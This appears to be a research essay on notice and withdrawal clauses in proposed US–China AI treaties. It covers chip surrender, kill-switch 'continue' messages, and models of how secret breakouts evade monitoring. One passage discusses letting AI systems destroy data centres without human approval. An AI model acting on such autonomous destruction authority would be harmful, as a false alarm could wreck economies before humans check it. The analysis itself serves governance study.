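Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one country that left to race could lead others to follow. They chose a twelve-month notice period to allow ample time for dismantling and certification. They cite the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires a year's notice, but acknowledge that the surrender of equipment goes beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find. They point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

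Another part of the draft helps explain why a departing member must surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips everywhere. A rogue state would then need longer to build superintelligence, because it would first have to learn to make chips. They decided against this because inspectors could track the chips and check their use. Inspectors leave when a member withdraws, so the main argument for letting it keep its chips no longer applies.

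A co-author of the draft has since told a reader online that he has little confidence in the withdrawal terms, because the team has no special expertise in them and governments would negotiate them heavily. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft does not require a state to name in its notice the events that justify withdrawal. It also sets no timetable within the twelve-month notice period, so a state could spend most of that period arguing about procedure and still have most of its chips when its membership ended.

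A state that handed over its chips in the third month and revoked its notice in the sixth would also have no stated right to get them back, which gives it another reason to delay the handover. Governments could fix both problems by requiring a withdrawing state to hand over a share of its chips each quarter and promising to return them if it revoked its notice.

### Whether a member that gives up its chips has really left

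An obvious objection to Article XV is that it hardly lets a state leave, because a state that withdraws loses the means to compete. It would escape inspections and the ban on research, but it would have less computing power than the members, who could keep using their chips for existing AI. Lawful exit would suit only a government that disliked the coalition's supervision and could do without large-scale AI.

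A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have no reason to use this route. It could cheat, or announce its immediate withdrawal and keep its chips, as North Korea kept its spent fuel in 2003. Other governments might refuse to join, a risk Helfer warned of with treaties that are hard to leave.

Article XV is meant to deny a withdrawing state the freedom to compete. If superintelligence could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, the other states cannot accept a withdrawal that lets one country build it. The duty to surrender chips would also reveal a withdrawing state's intentions. If it gave notice and then refused to move its first cluster, the other states would be warned months before its membership ended.

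The duty also need not discourage smaller states from joining. Under the draft, a country that stayed out would have trouble buying AI chips and would face the same Protective Actions as one that left. If it joined, it would get monitored chips and existing models, and if it later left, it would be in roughly the same position as if it had never joined.

That reasoning doesn't work for the United States or China. If either refused to join, there would be no agreement to exclude it from, so by signing it would risk losses it could otherwise avoid. The terms would also be hardest to enforce against these two countries. Nobody could remove chips from the United States without its consent, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States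 and China are the council's first members, so either could veto an inspection of itself, although routine monitoring would continue.

Withdrawal would change a state's legal position more than Article XV suggests. Members agree not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it, but a state that withdrew would no longer be bound by that promise. The coalition also could not rely on the treaty for a right to attack that state. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that training an AI model is one.

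The objection is therefore largely right about competitors. For them, Article XV is closer to a disarmament procedure than to a right of exit, and its main benefit is that they can withdraw without being attacked.

### Four months, because of a country outside the agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice before withdrawal. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement limiting the computing power used to train a model, and that they cannot switch off one another's chips. The main penalty for breaking the agreement is therefore damage to a state's reputation. This makes a withdrawal clause more important, because a member that felt trapped could break the limit instead.

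Finke works out the length of the notice period from a scenario. A country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Finke gives construction times of about four months for the fastest data centre of this kind completed so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one that would draw a gigawatt of power. He chooses the shorter time, which is less than most of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample.

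Suppose the outsider starts building a data centre on 1 March and a member gives notice on 1 April, which frees the member on 1 August. If construction takes four months, the outsider finishes on 1 July, a month before the member is free. If it takes twelve, the member is free seven months before the data centre opens. The one-month lead in the first case overstates the outsider's advantage, because the outsider still has to train its model, while the members already have data centres and could start larger runs as soon as the limit no longer bound them.

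Finke therefore thinks four months is the longest delay a member could tolerate while an outsider builds. He did not calculate it to protect the members that stay from the one that leaves. If the United States gave notice because of the outsider, China would lose its assurance about the United States as well. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and China would stay bound longer than the United States unless it gave notice at once. A withdrawal made in response to a third country could restart the race between the two main members.

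The calculation also depends on how well members can monitor and limit outsiders' computing power. Finke's scenario assumes they can neither predict nor prevent its growth, though he notes that large-scale monitoring of chips might change this. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to keep chips away from outsiders. Even without global enforcement, they think the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up with those two. With that much warning, a member could give twelve months' notice and still be free of the treaty before the outsider caught up.

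Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The only remaining reason to leave would be a dispute among members, and he thinks such exits have a poor record under the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. His agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it by two years or agreed on conditions for relaxing the limit, so no member would be bound indefinitely even without the clause.

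This argument about who needs the clause is reasonable, but his example of success, the Washington Naval Treaty, supports it poorly because Japan used that treaty's exit clause to leave. An expiry date also gives every developer five years' notice that the limit may end, and Finke observes that developers who expect a limit to lapse could use the time to prepare.

Even without the clause, a government could still claim that a fundamental change of circumstances had released it, and Finke thinks an outsider's unexpected progress is a likely basis for such a claim. But the claim would have the same weakness as Ukraine's over the landmine ban, since negotiators who dropped the clause because they saw no capable outsider would plainly have foreseen the possibility of one. The dispute could take longer than four months.

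### Plan A: destroying the chips if the deal breaks down

*AI 2040* (July 2026), known as Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, which presents it as a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They slow improvements in AI software but keep building data centres, and each country can see how the other is using its data centres.

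The plan is meant to make this growth reversible. If the deal breaks down, the computing capacity added since it began is destroyed, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. The United States and China could each hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's centres without killing anyone or attacking the other's territory.

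Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the mechanism in more detail. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. A government that detected a violation would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Chips that existed before the deal would be in cold storage, out of the rival's reach.

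*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes a breakdown of the agreement as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls such a collapse the biggest risk of moving too slowly and cites New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as precedents.

Destroying new chips would not restore the balance that existed when the deal began. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China 20 per cent, but the United States would hold 80 per cent of the stored chips and China 8 per cent. Destroying the new chips would therefore cut China's capacity from more than half of America's to a tenth. But China would keep the AI methods it had learned from the deal's publication rules, and Forethought worries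 that these would leave it much stronger than before.

Forethought also doubts that a government would go through with the destruction. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. Fear of mutual ruin deters either side from starting a nuclear war, but here it would protect the side that had broken the deal. The violator might also have copied its best models elsewhere before losing its chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan contains almost no procedures for the two governments to make decisions.

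Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then lead the systems to destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked whether the alarm was real.

### What could change during each notice period

A rough way to measure these delays is by how much AI capabilities grow during them. METR tracks the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates were slower, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. The table shows the growth at both rates.

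| Terms | Notice | Leaver's chips | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Three to four months | Unaffected | 1.7 to 2 times | 2 to 2.6 times |
| Finke | Four months | No duty to give them up | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| Scher and colleagues | Twelve months | Removed or disabled | 8 times | 17 times |

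At the slower rate, a developer whose models could handle tasks of two working days would reach four days after four months and sixteen days after twelve months. These projections assume that nobody restrains the developer, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would have stopped most of this progress, so only a country that was outside the agreement or cheating could make an eightfold gain. Finke's limit covers only computing power, and he expects better data and algorithms to keep improving the members' models too.

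Under Plan A, months could be the wrong unit for a notice period. Forethought calculates that computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These estimates are speculative because nobody has observed such an explosion, but if they are roughly right, a government that needed several days to confirm a violation could act too late.

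### Reversibility as a replacement for notice, or a support for it

Destroying chips would delay even a government that left without notice, because it would have to rebuild the lost capacity. By the figures Finke cites, building a new data centre would take between four and twelve months, as long as the notice periods in the two proposals.

The delay would last only if the leaver could not replace its chips quickly. Forethought points out that the rival would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which could make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. Models and research methods would survive the destruction. Reversibility could replace notice early in the deal, when there was less to destroy, but reversal would become harder as the economy grew more dependent on the new chips.

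Notice could make the destruction easier to accept. Suppose the United States gave twelve months' notice on 1 January 2034. China could keep sending "continue" messages until the end of the year, while American companies moved essential services to the stored chips. If the United States left suddenly, China would stop sending the messages at once. A country that gave lawful notice could therefore use its chips for another year, an incentive that Article XV lacks, and nobody would have to decide in a crisis whether to destroy anything.

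Scher and colleagues mention similar options for governments worried about withdrawals. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it. Scher and colleagues left these options out of the draft, which they say keeps to minimal methods of deterrence.

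During the year of continued use, a withdrawing country could still copy models, look for ways around the switch, or prepare troops to defend its data centres. Forethought's proposal to keep a country's forces away from the states that host its chips would address only the last of these risks.

The host countries would also need exit terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although their governments would bargain for their own interests. A new Canadian government might refuse to let another country destroy buildings on its soil, or order the data centres to close. If Canada could leave on three months' notice, China might have to move or lose its chips long before a twelve-month notice period between China and the United States ended.

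## Whether a delay changes the decision to leave

The notice periods in the proposed AI treaties are meant to allow time for surrendering chips or for responding to a country outside the agreement. A delay might also lead a member to change its mind and stay, though past withdrawals offer only limited evidence of this.

| Withdrawal | Notice required | Parties | Outcome | Apparent cause of reversal |
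|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaty (1934) | Two years | Competitors | Completed | |
| Soviet Union, test moratorium (1961) | None | Competitors | Completed | |
| United States, International Labour Organization (1975) | Two years | Partners | Completed | |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty (1993) | Three months | Competitors | Suspended with a day left | American assurances |
| United States, ABM Treaty (2001) | Six months | Competitors | Completed | |
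| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty (2003) | Three months, but it offered one day | Competitors | Completed, status disputed | |
| South Africa, Criminal Court (2016) | One year | Partners | Reversed | Court order |
| Gambia, Criminal Court (2016) | One year | Partners | Reversed | New president |
| Burundi (2016) and the Philippines (2018), Criminal Court | One year | Partners | Completed | |
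| Britain, European Union (2017) | Two years, extended | Partners | Completed | |
| United States, INF Treaty (2019) | Six months | Competitors | Completed | |
| United States, Paris Agreement (2019 and 2025) | One year | Partners | Completed | |
| United States, WHO (2020) | One year | Partners | Reversed | New president |
| United States, WHO (2025) | One year | Partners | Completed, disputed by the WHO | |
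| Five European states, Mine Ban Convention (2025) | Six months | Partners, with a rival outside | Completed | |
| Hungary, Criminal Court (2025) | One year | Partners | Reversed | New government |
| Anthropic, pledge to pause (2026) | None | Competitors | Completed | |

Of the 21 formal notices in the table, five did not lead to an exit. All seven withdrawals on six months' notice went ahead. So did all three on two years' notice, although the United States and Britain both changed leaders during theirs. Longer notice therefore does not simply produce more reversals. Some reversals did not last. The United States later gave the WHO a new notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal again.

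These figures do not show how likely a government is to reverse its notice, because the cases are famous ones involving weapons, large donors or last-minute drama. A small state that quietly takes back a notice attracts little attention, and Helfer's count of withdrawals also omits such notices. The table leaves out governments that never gave notice, including those that only threatened to leave, as Iran's politicians have done, and any that the delay deterred. Those governments were probably less determined than the ones that gave formal notice, so a delay may mostly dissuade governments that are not in the table.

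Without the delay, Hungary would have left the International Criminal Court in June 2025, but Magyar's government might well have rejoined, as Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement. If so, voters changed the decision, and the notice period only spared Hungary a gap in its membership.

### Cooling-off periods before strikes

Measuring the effect of a delay requires comparing many disputes, some with a delay and some without. Canada allows this comparison because each province sets most of its own labour rules. Many provinces require a government conciliator to try to help the union and the employer agree. If that fails, some make the union wait between two days and three weeks before it can lawfully strike.

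*The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) compares provinces with different rules and examines what happened when the rules changed. Its data cover 4,340 private-sector negotiations between January 1967 and March 1993, each covering at least 500 workers. About 16 per cent of such negotiations led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days.

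Ten extra days of cooling-off lowered the estimated chance of a strike by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about eight. The estimated effect on the length of strikes was zero, and this evidence is better because it covers nearly 13,000 strikes of all sizes. Cramton and colleagues conclude that compulsory conciliation and cooling-off periods did little to reduce strikes. They suggest that unions and employers already use whatever procedures help them, so requiring one adds little. The same may be true of governments, which can negotiate for months before one of them gives notice of withdrawal.

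Cooling-off periods did seem to affect settlement terms. Wages were about 4 per cent lower for every ten days of required waiting, perhaps because the wait weakens a union's threat to strike. Dachis and Hebdon (2010), in *The Laws of Unintended Consequence*, point out that a long delay might let an employer stockpile goods and so withstand more and longer strikes. Partners in a safety commitment could likewise use a notice period to find other sources of money, and so have less reason to offer the departing member concessions. A delay can therefore weaken a member's bargaining position even if it doesn't persuade that member to stay.

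Laws requiring a majority of union members to approve a strike had a larger estimated effect than the required waiting period. Strikes were about seven percentage points less likely where such laws applied. Cramton and colleagues infer that union leaders sometimes call strikes that most members do not support.

Later research casts doubt on this result. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements* (Campolieti, Dachis and Hebdon, 2014) uses Canadian data from 1978 to 2008. Negotiations in the same province and year fall under the same laws, so they are not independent tests of those laws. After accounting for this, the paper finds no statistically significant effect of the bargaining laws on how often strikes occurred.

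A strike is only partly like a treaty withdrawal. A union strikes to get a better contract and expects its members to return to work, but a government may leave a treaty to be free of it. The results are therefore most relevant to governments that give notice in order to bargain. The Canadian delays were also much shorter than most notice periods.

### Delays in bargaining experiments

Experiments can test more directly whether anger fades, because the experimenter can keep everything else the same. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people, mostly students, to play a version of the ultimatum game online. One player proposed splitting ten units of play money either equally or eight to two in the proposer's favor. The other player, the responder, could accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who rejects the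 low offer gives up two units, and research on the game links such rejections to anger at unfair treatment.

Responders learned that they could reconsider only after they had made their first decision. They received an email 24 hours later inviting them to decide again, and the proposer learned only the final answer. For each unit, some pairs received one euro in cash, while others received a lottery ticket worth one euro on average, with a chance to win one of six 500-euro prizes.

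| Payment | Responders offered two units | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling-off works when the stakes seem high, but their evidence is limited. In the lottery group, eleven people switched from rejecting to accepting and three switched the other way. The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level in their one-sided test (P = 0.029), but a two-sided test gives about 0.057. The published version, *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015), still reports a reduction in rejections, but its abstract no longer calls the reduction significant. The stakes were also modest, since two tickets were worth only two euros on average.

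Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, found a far larger effect from a delay of about ten minutes. They asked 168 students at Maastricht University to divide ten euros in pairs. In half of the pairs, the responder filled in a questionnaire between seeing the offer and answering it. In the other half, the responder could answer at once. Responders accepted 66 per cent of one-euro offers with the delay, compared with none without it, and 75 per cent of two-euro offers, compared with 16 per cent. But each group had only 42 pairs, and not all proposers made low offers, so these percentages come from few decisions.

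The timing of the delay may explain the difference. Grimm and Mengel made responders wait before answering, while those in the online experiment had to reverse a decision they had already made. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to do that. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A notice period is more like the online experiment, because the delay comes after the government has decided. Reversing is probably harder for a government, since it has announced its decision publicly, whereas the proposers in the experiment never learned of the first answer. If the timing matters, a delay before the announcement could have more effect than one after it. A treaty or a national constitution could create such a delay by requiring parliament to debate a withdrawal before the government gives notice.

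### Anger, information and a change of decision-makers

A delay can change a decision because anger fades, new information arrives, or different people take charge. The two experiments test only whether anger fades, since the same person considered the same offer and received no new information about it.

By the time a government gives notice, much of its anger may already have passed. Trump halted funding to the WHO in April 2020 but did not give notice until July, and the Latvian and Lithuanian parliaments approved leaving the landmine ban weeks before their governments gave formal notice. A few executives can change a company's policy much faster, so even a short delay might prevent some rash decisions at companies. However, experiments in which students divide ten euros are weak evidence of how executives behave.

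The strike studies cannot distinguish the effect of fading anger from that of new information. In the model Cramton and colleagues use, strikes occur because the union does not know how much the employer can afford. Waiting helps only if the union learns something credible in the meantime, and an employer has reason to say it cannot afford more even when it can. A similar problem arose under the INF Treaty in 2019, when six months passed without Russia giving the United States proof that it had complied. AI companies might learn more during a delay, since new tests could change their view of a model's dangers or a competitor could offer to accept the same restraint.

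Four of the five reversals in the table followed a change of leader or a court order, but neither the experiments nor the cooling-off studies test the effect of this kind of change. The strike-vote laws come closest, because they shift the final decision from union leaders to members.

Elections and courts can change who makes decisions in a government, but such a change would be unusual in a company. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it has no regular date for doing so, and a dismissal would seldom fall within a ninety-day notice period. A company could instead require an independent body to vote again at the end of the notice period before a safety pledge lapsed. The second vote would let people other than the executives who proposed the change consider what had happened since notice was given.

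### Notice as a bargaining threat

A delay can also make a dispute worse. Cramton and colleagues cite the view that compulsory conciliation can "heat up" negotiations and give both sides time to prepare for a strike. In their model, an employer also has a reason to hold out, because enduring a costly strike is one way to convince the union that the firm cannot pay more.

A government that has given notice may wait until the last few days to revoke it, even if it would rather stay, because the other parties may conclude from an early reversal that it was bluffing. In 1993, North Korea's serious bargaining with the United States began five days before its notice period ended. In a case like that, a longer notice period might only postpone the serious talks.

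Some governments may end a treaty mainly to renegotiate it. In *Strategized Exit*, Wu (2024) studied 473 investment treaties between pairs of countries, 160 of which one party had ended without the other's consent. Most investment treaties have a sunset clause, which continues to protect existing investments for a period after such a termination. Wu found that governments were more likely to terminate treaties with longer sunset clauses, even though a longer clause delays the freedom a government gains by leaving. The association was strongest when the economically weaker country's growth was declining.

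Wu argues that a weaker country terminates a treaty to put pressure on its partner. Termination leaves the partner's existing investors protected but not its new ones, so its government has a reason to negotiate a replacement. For example, Indonesia ended its 2005 treaty with Singapore in 2016, which triggered a ten-year sunset clause, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. Wu also cites research by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas on governments that threaten to leave international organisations to push for reform. Such threats can be particularly useful to members with substantial political or economic influence.

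This explanation does not fully account for the effect of the clause's length, because new investors lose their protection when the treaty ends, whether the sunset clause lasts five years or twenty. A longer clause might make termination easier, because the government can leave without alarming companies that have already invested. Long clauses may also be more common in the treaties that weaker countries most want to escape.

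Unlike notice periods, sunset clauses also take effect only after the exit. Wu's study therefore supports the claim that governments use termination to reopen negotiations more strongly than the claim that longer notice would encourage them to do so.

If a notice period encourages governments to threaten withdrawal as a bargaining tactic, the share of notices they reverse is a poor measure of whether cooling-off works. A government that can freely revoke its notice risks little by giving it, so a long notice period might produce more notices and more reversals without retaining any member that seriously meant to leave. Partners can usually wait to see whether such a threat is serious, but competitors may not be able to. If they start preparing for the agreement to end, a notice meant as a bluff could restart the race between them.

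## How long a notice period must be to protect those who stay

A notice period can protect the remaining parties by giving them time to respond, even if it doesn't change the leaver's decision. A short formula can show how much notice they need, given the leaver's preparation and the time the others need to respond. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

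### A condition for competitors

Suppose a party gives notice when it still needs B months of unrestricted work to gain an advantage. The notice period lasts N months, and each month of lawful preparation during it achieves a fraction p of what a month of unrestricted work would. If the agreement bans all preparation, p is 0. If it bans only the last step, such as exploding a bomb, p is close to 1.

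When the notice period ends, the leaver has B − pN months of work left, or none if it has already finished. It therefore gains its advantage N + max(0, B − pN) months after giving notice, where "max" means the larger of the two values. The other parties need R months from the notice to protect themselves. If they may start at once, they will be ready in time when

N + max(0, B − pN) ≥ R

If a leaver needs six months (B = 6) and its rivals need ten (R = 10), the leaver would be ahead for four months without a notice period. The table shows the shortest notice period that eliminates that lead.

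| Preparation allowed (p) | Shortest sufficient notice | Work the leaver has left when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 4 months | 6 months |
| Half (0.5) | 8 months | 2 months |
| All (1) | 10 months | None |

The required notice already reaches ten months when p is 0.6. A leaver that can prepare faster than that finishes early and waits for the notice period to end. A notice period as long as the others' response time is therefore always enough, provided the leaver obeys the agreement until the last day. Drafters who cannot estimate B or p could safely use that length.

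The leaver also chooses when to give notice, so it can prepare beforehand, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. If it has already done half of the six months' work when it gives notice, the shortest sufficient notice rises from four months to seven when the agreement bans further preparation, and from eight months to ten when the agreement allows preparation at half speed.

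Hesitation by the other parties has a similar effect. If they spend a month wondering whether the notice is a bluff, they need eleven months instead of ten. The notice period must then be one month longer if p is 0. If p is 0.5, it must be two months longer, because the leaver uses half of any extra time to prepare.

### When the others must wait too

The remaining parties can start responding at once in ways the agreement does not restrict, such as securing their computers. But if they want to answer a rival's larger AI model by training one of their own, the agreement binds them too. If the agreement releases everyone on the same day, the others are ready after N + max(0, R − pN) months. A longer notice period then holds back the others as well as the leaver.

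| When the others become free | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the notice | 4 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| On the same day as the leaver | No length is enough | 20 months | 10 months |
| One month after the leaver | No length is enough | No length is enough | No length is enough |

The Washington Naval Treaty followed the rule in the second row. The third row describes a treaty in which each party must give its own notice and the others take a month to decide. In that case, the leaver's advantage may be small. With 20 months' notice and half the work allowed, the others would be only one month behind. But with no preparation allowed, they would be five months behind however long the notice period.

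Allowing preparation also has the opposite effect when the others must wait. In the first row, preparation helps the leaver, so the notice period must be longer. In the second row, only preparation lets the slower parties catch up before the limits end.

A treaty could let the remaining parties prepare without restriction from the day notice is given, but bar them from using the results until the withdrawal takes effect. This would protect them as well as releasing them fully at once, because the leaver cannot use its own work before the withdrawal takes effect either. It would suit an activity with a separate final step, such as deploying a missile. It would work less well for an AI model, since a company that had finished training one would already have most of what the agreement was meant to prevent.

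Early release would also complicate revocation. If a party changed its mind in the ninth month, its rivals would have nearly finished preparing, so the treaty would have to specify whether they must dismantle what they had built.

### A secret advance during an AI pause

The six and ten months in the example are fixed, but the corresponding times for AI could change while an agreement was in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause between two countries. It covers secret advances, not announced withdrawals, and all the numbers in its main example are assumptions.

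One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods developed in the leading country. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

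Now both countries agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close and more computing power to close it. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start to 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

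The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Monitoring must detect cheating by the follower within that window. If inspections produce on average m findings a month when a country is cheating, the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. After a finding, the other country can restart its programme, and the two race openly.

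Gan gives each country the same payoffs, in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause, before paying for monitoring | 2.5 |
| Break out without an answer from the rival | 3.2 |
| Race openly | 1.0 |
| Keep waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Restarting after a finding pays more than waiting, so the threat to restart is credible. An agreement must then meet two conditions:

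- Deterrence: cheating must not pay more on average than complying. With these payoffs, m must be at least 0.383 divided by w. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), which measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation.
- Participation: monitoring must not cost either country more than it gains by avoiding a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Each country pays 27m, so m can be at most about 0.056.

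The countries can meet both conditions only while the response window is at least 6.89 months. At the start they need about 0.032 findings a month, which they can manage. By month 24 they need 0.067, and both would rather race than meet that requirement. They could support the agreement until month 18.9 at the latest, assuming the leader can restart immediately, but this date changes considerably with the assumptions.

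| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never supportable |

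If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops at month 31.8 because the pause would then end on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

In this model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a secret advance has only a 32 per cent chance of catching one in time, so a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. The calculation assumes that governments know their payoffs and base their decisions on average payoffs. Those payoffs depend on the values given to survival and strategic control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides these values.

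The definition of winning matters even more. Gan counts the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. But if the leader waits out the whole pause and then restarts, it still becomes the first, in month 39.6, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If winning meant building that AI first, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive.

The results also change if the countries expect a race to carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as the paper's AI development scenario implies. At first the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower breaking the agreement, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but the agreement could be sustained only until month 10.4.

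The claim that the response window shrinks is therefore better supported than any of these dates. The window shrinks because the follower in this model can accumulate chips that it could later use in secret. If an agreement also stopped the growth of computing power, the follower's catch-up time in the model would not fall.

### A fixed notice period as computing power grows

Gan gives an example of how a fixed response standard can become too slow. Suppose the countries agree that inspectors must detect a violation within a year, which is fast enough on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before the discovery.

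A notice period set when the agreement is signed could become too short for the same reason, although this is an inference from Gan's model, not one of its results. Suppose the leaver's six months of work shrink in proportion to the follower's catch-up time, to 4.3 months after one year and 2.9 after two. If the others still need ten months and the agreement bans preparation, the shortest sufficient notice rises from 4 months to 5.7 after one year and 7.1 after two. If the agreement allows half of the work, the shortest sufficient notice rises from 8 months to 10 within the first year and stays there.

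More computing power could also speed up the response. If the ten months the others need to respond shrank in the same proportion, then after two years four months' notice would be more than they needed. Which effect is larger depends on how they plan to protect themselves. More chips would help them train a competing model faster but would do little to speed up legislation or the construction of physical defences.

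Technical change could undermine the terms of both draft AI agreements. Finke, who recommends four months' notice, assumes that data centres will not become faster to build, but notes that they might, especially if it becomes easier to build one at the smallest scale the agreement restricts. Scher and colleagues, who propose twelve months, believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that progress in AI could make it less effective.

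One remedy is to make the notice period as long as the slowest response the parties expect to need, which would remain sufficient however fast the leaver became. Another is to review the length every year. The parties should ideally agree in advance on the method for calculating it, because a party already thinking of leaving would have a reason to block an increase.

### Giving notice, suspending or cheating

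A notice period protects the remaining parties only if the party that wants to leave gives notice. Leaving lawfully therefore has to be more attractive to a competitor than the alternatives.

In the earlier example, the leaver needs six months of unrestricted work and the others need ten months to respond. If the leaver breaches the commitment secretly, the others start responding only when they discover the breach.

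| Route | Leaver gains its advantage | Others are ready | Leaver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months' notice, half of the work allowed | Month 10 | Month 10 | None |
| Immediate open suspension | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Secret breach, discovered after one month | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| Secret breach, discovered after six months | Month 6 | Month 16 | 10 months |
| Secret breach at half speed, discovered after two months | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

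The length of the notice period does not affect the last four rows. Lengthening it from zero to eight months removes the four-month lead that a party could gain by leaving openly, but the party could still gain five to ten months by cheating at full speed. A notice period that better protects the other parties therefore gives a party seeking an advantage less reason to give notice.

A government can avoid the delay openly by suspending its obligations, as the United States did under the INF Treaty in 2019, but suspension needs a legal justification and alerts rivals immediately. A government with evidence of a rival's breach might prefer suspension to either of the other routes. Without such evidence, it would have to invent a breach or rely on a weaker argument, such as changed circumstances.

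Many governments would still prefer to give notice. Some want to escape an agreement's cost or inspections and gain nothing from surprise. A secret programme also needs many people to stay silent, and its discovery could bring sanctions or an attack. Helfer argues that a state which announces its withdrawal and accepts scrutiny shows some respect for international law, and that others treat it differently from a state in breach. He also points out that a departing state gives up the agreement's benefits, including information exchange and monitoring. But a state that cheats keeps these benefits until it is caught, so it can keep monitoring its rival's programme while hiding its own.

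Gan's payoffs can be used to estimate how much worse getting caught cheating would have to be than withdrawing openly. A country caught cheating ends up in an open race, worth 1.0. If an announced withdrawal also led to an open race, a country that wanted to leave would have nothing to lose by cheating first. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a country content with the agreement. At that chance, notice would be as attractive as cheating only if getting caught carried an extra penalty of about 4.7, which is more than a successful breakout is worth. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of about 0.24 would be enough.

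However, raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent within a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring as the minimum at the start of the pause. Under Gan's cost assumption, that monitoring would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The parties would need much cheaper inspections, a severe penalty for cheating, or a benefit reserved for countries that withdraw honestly.

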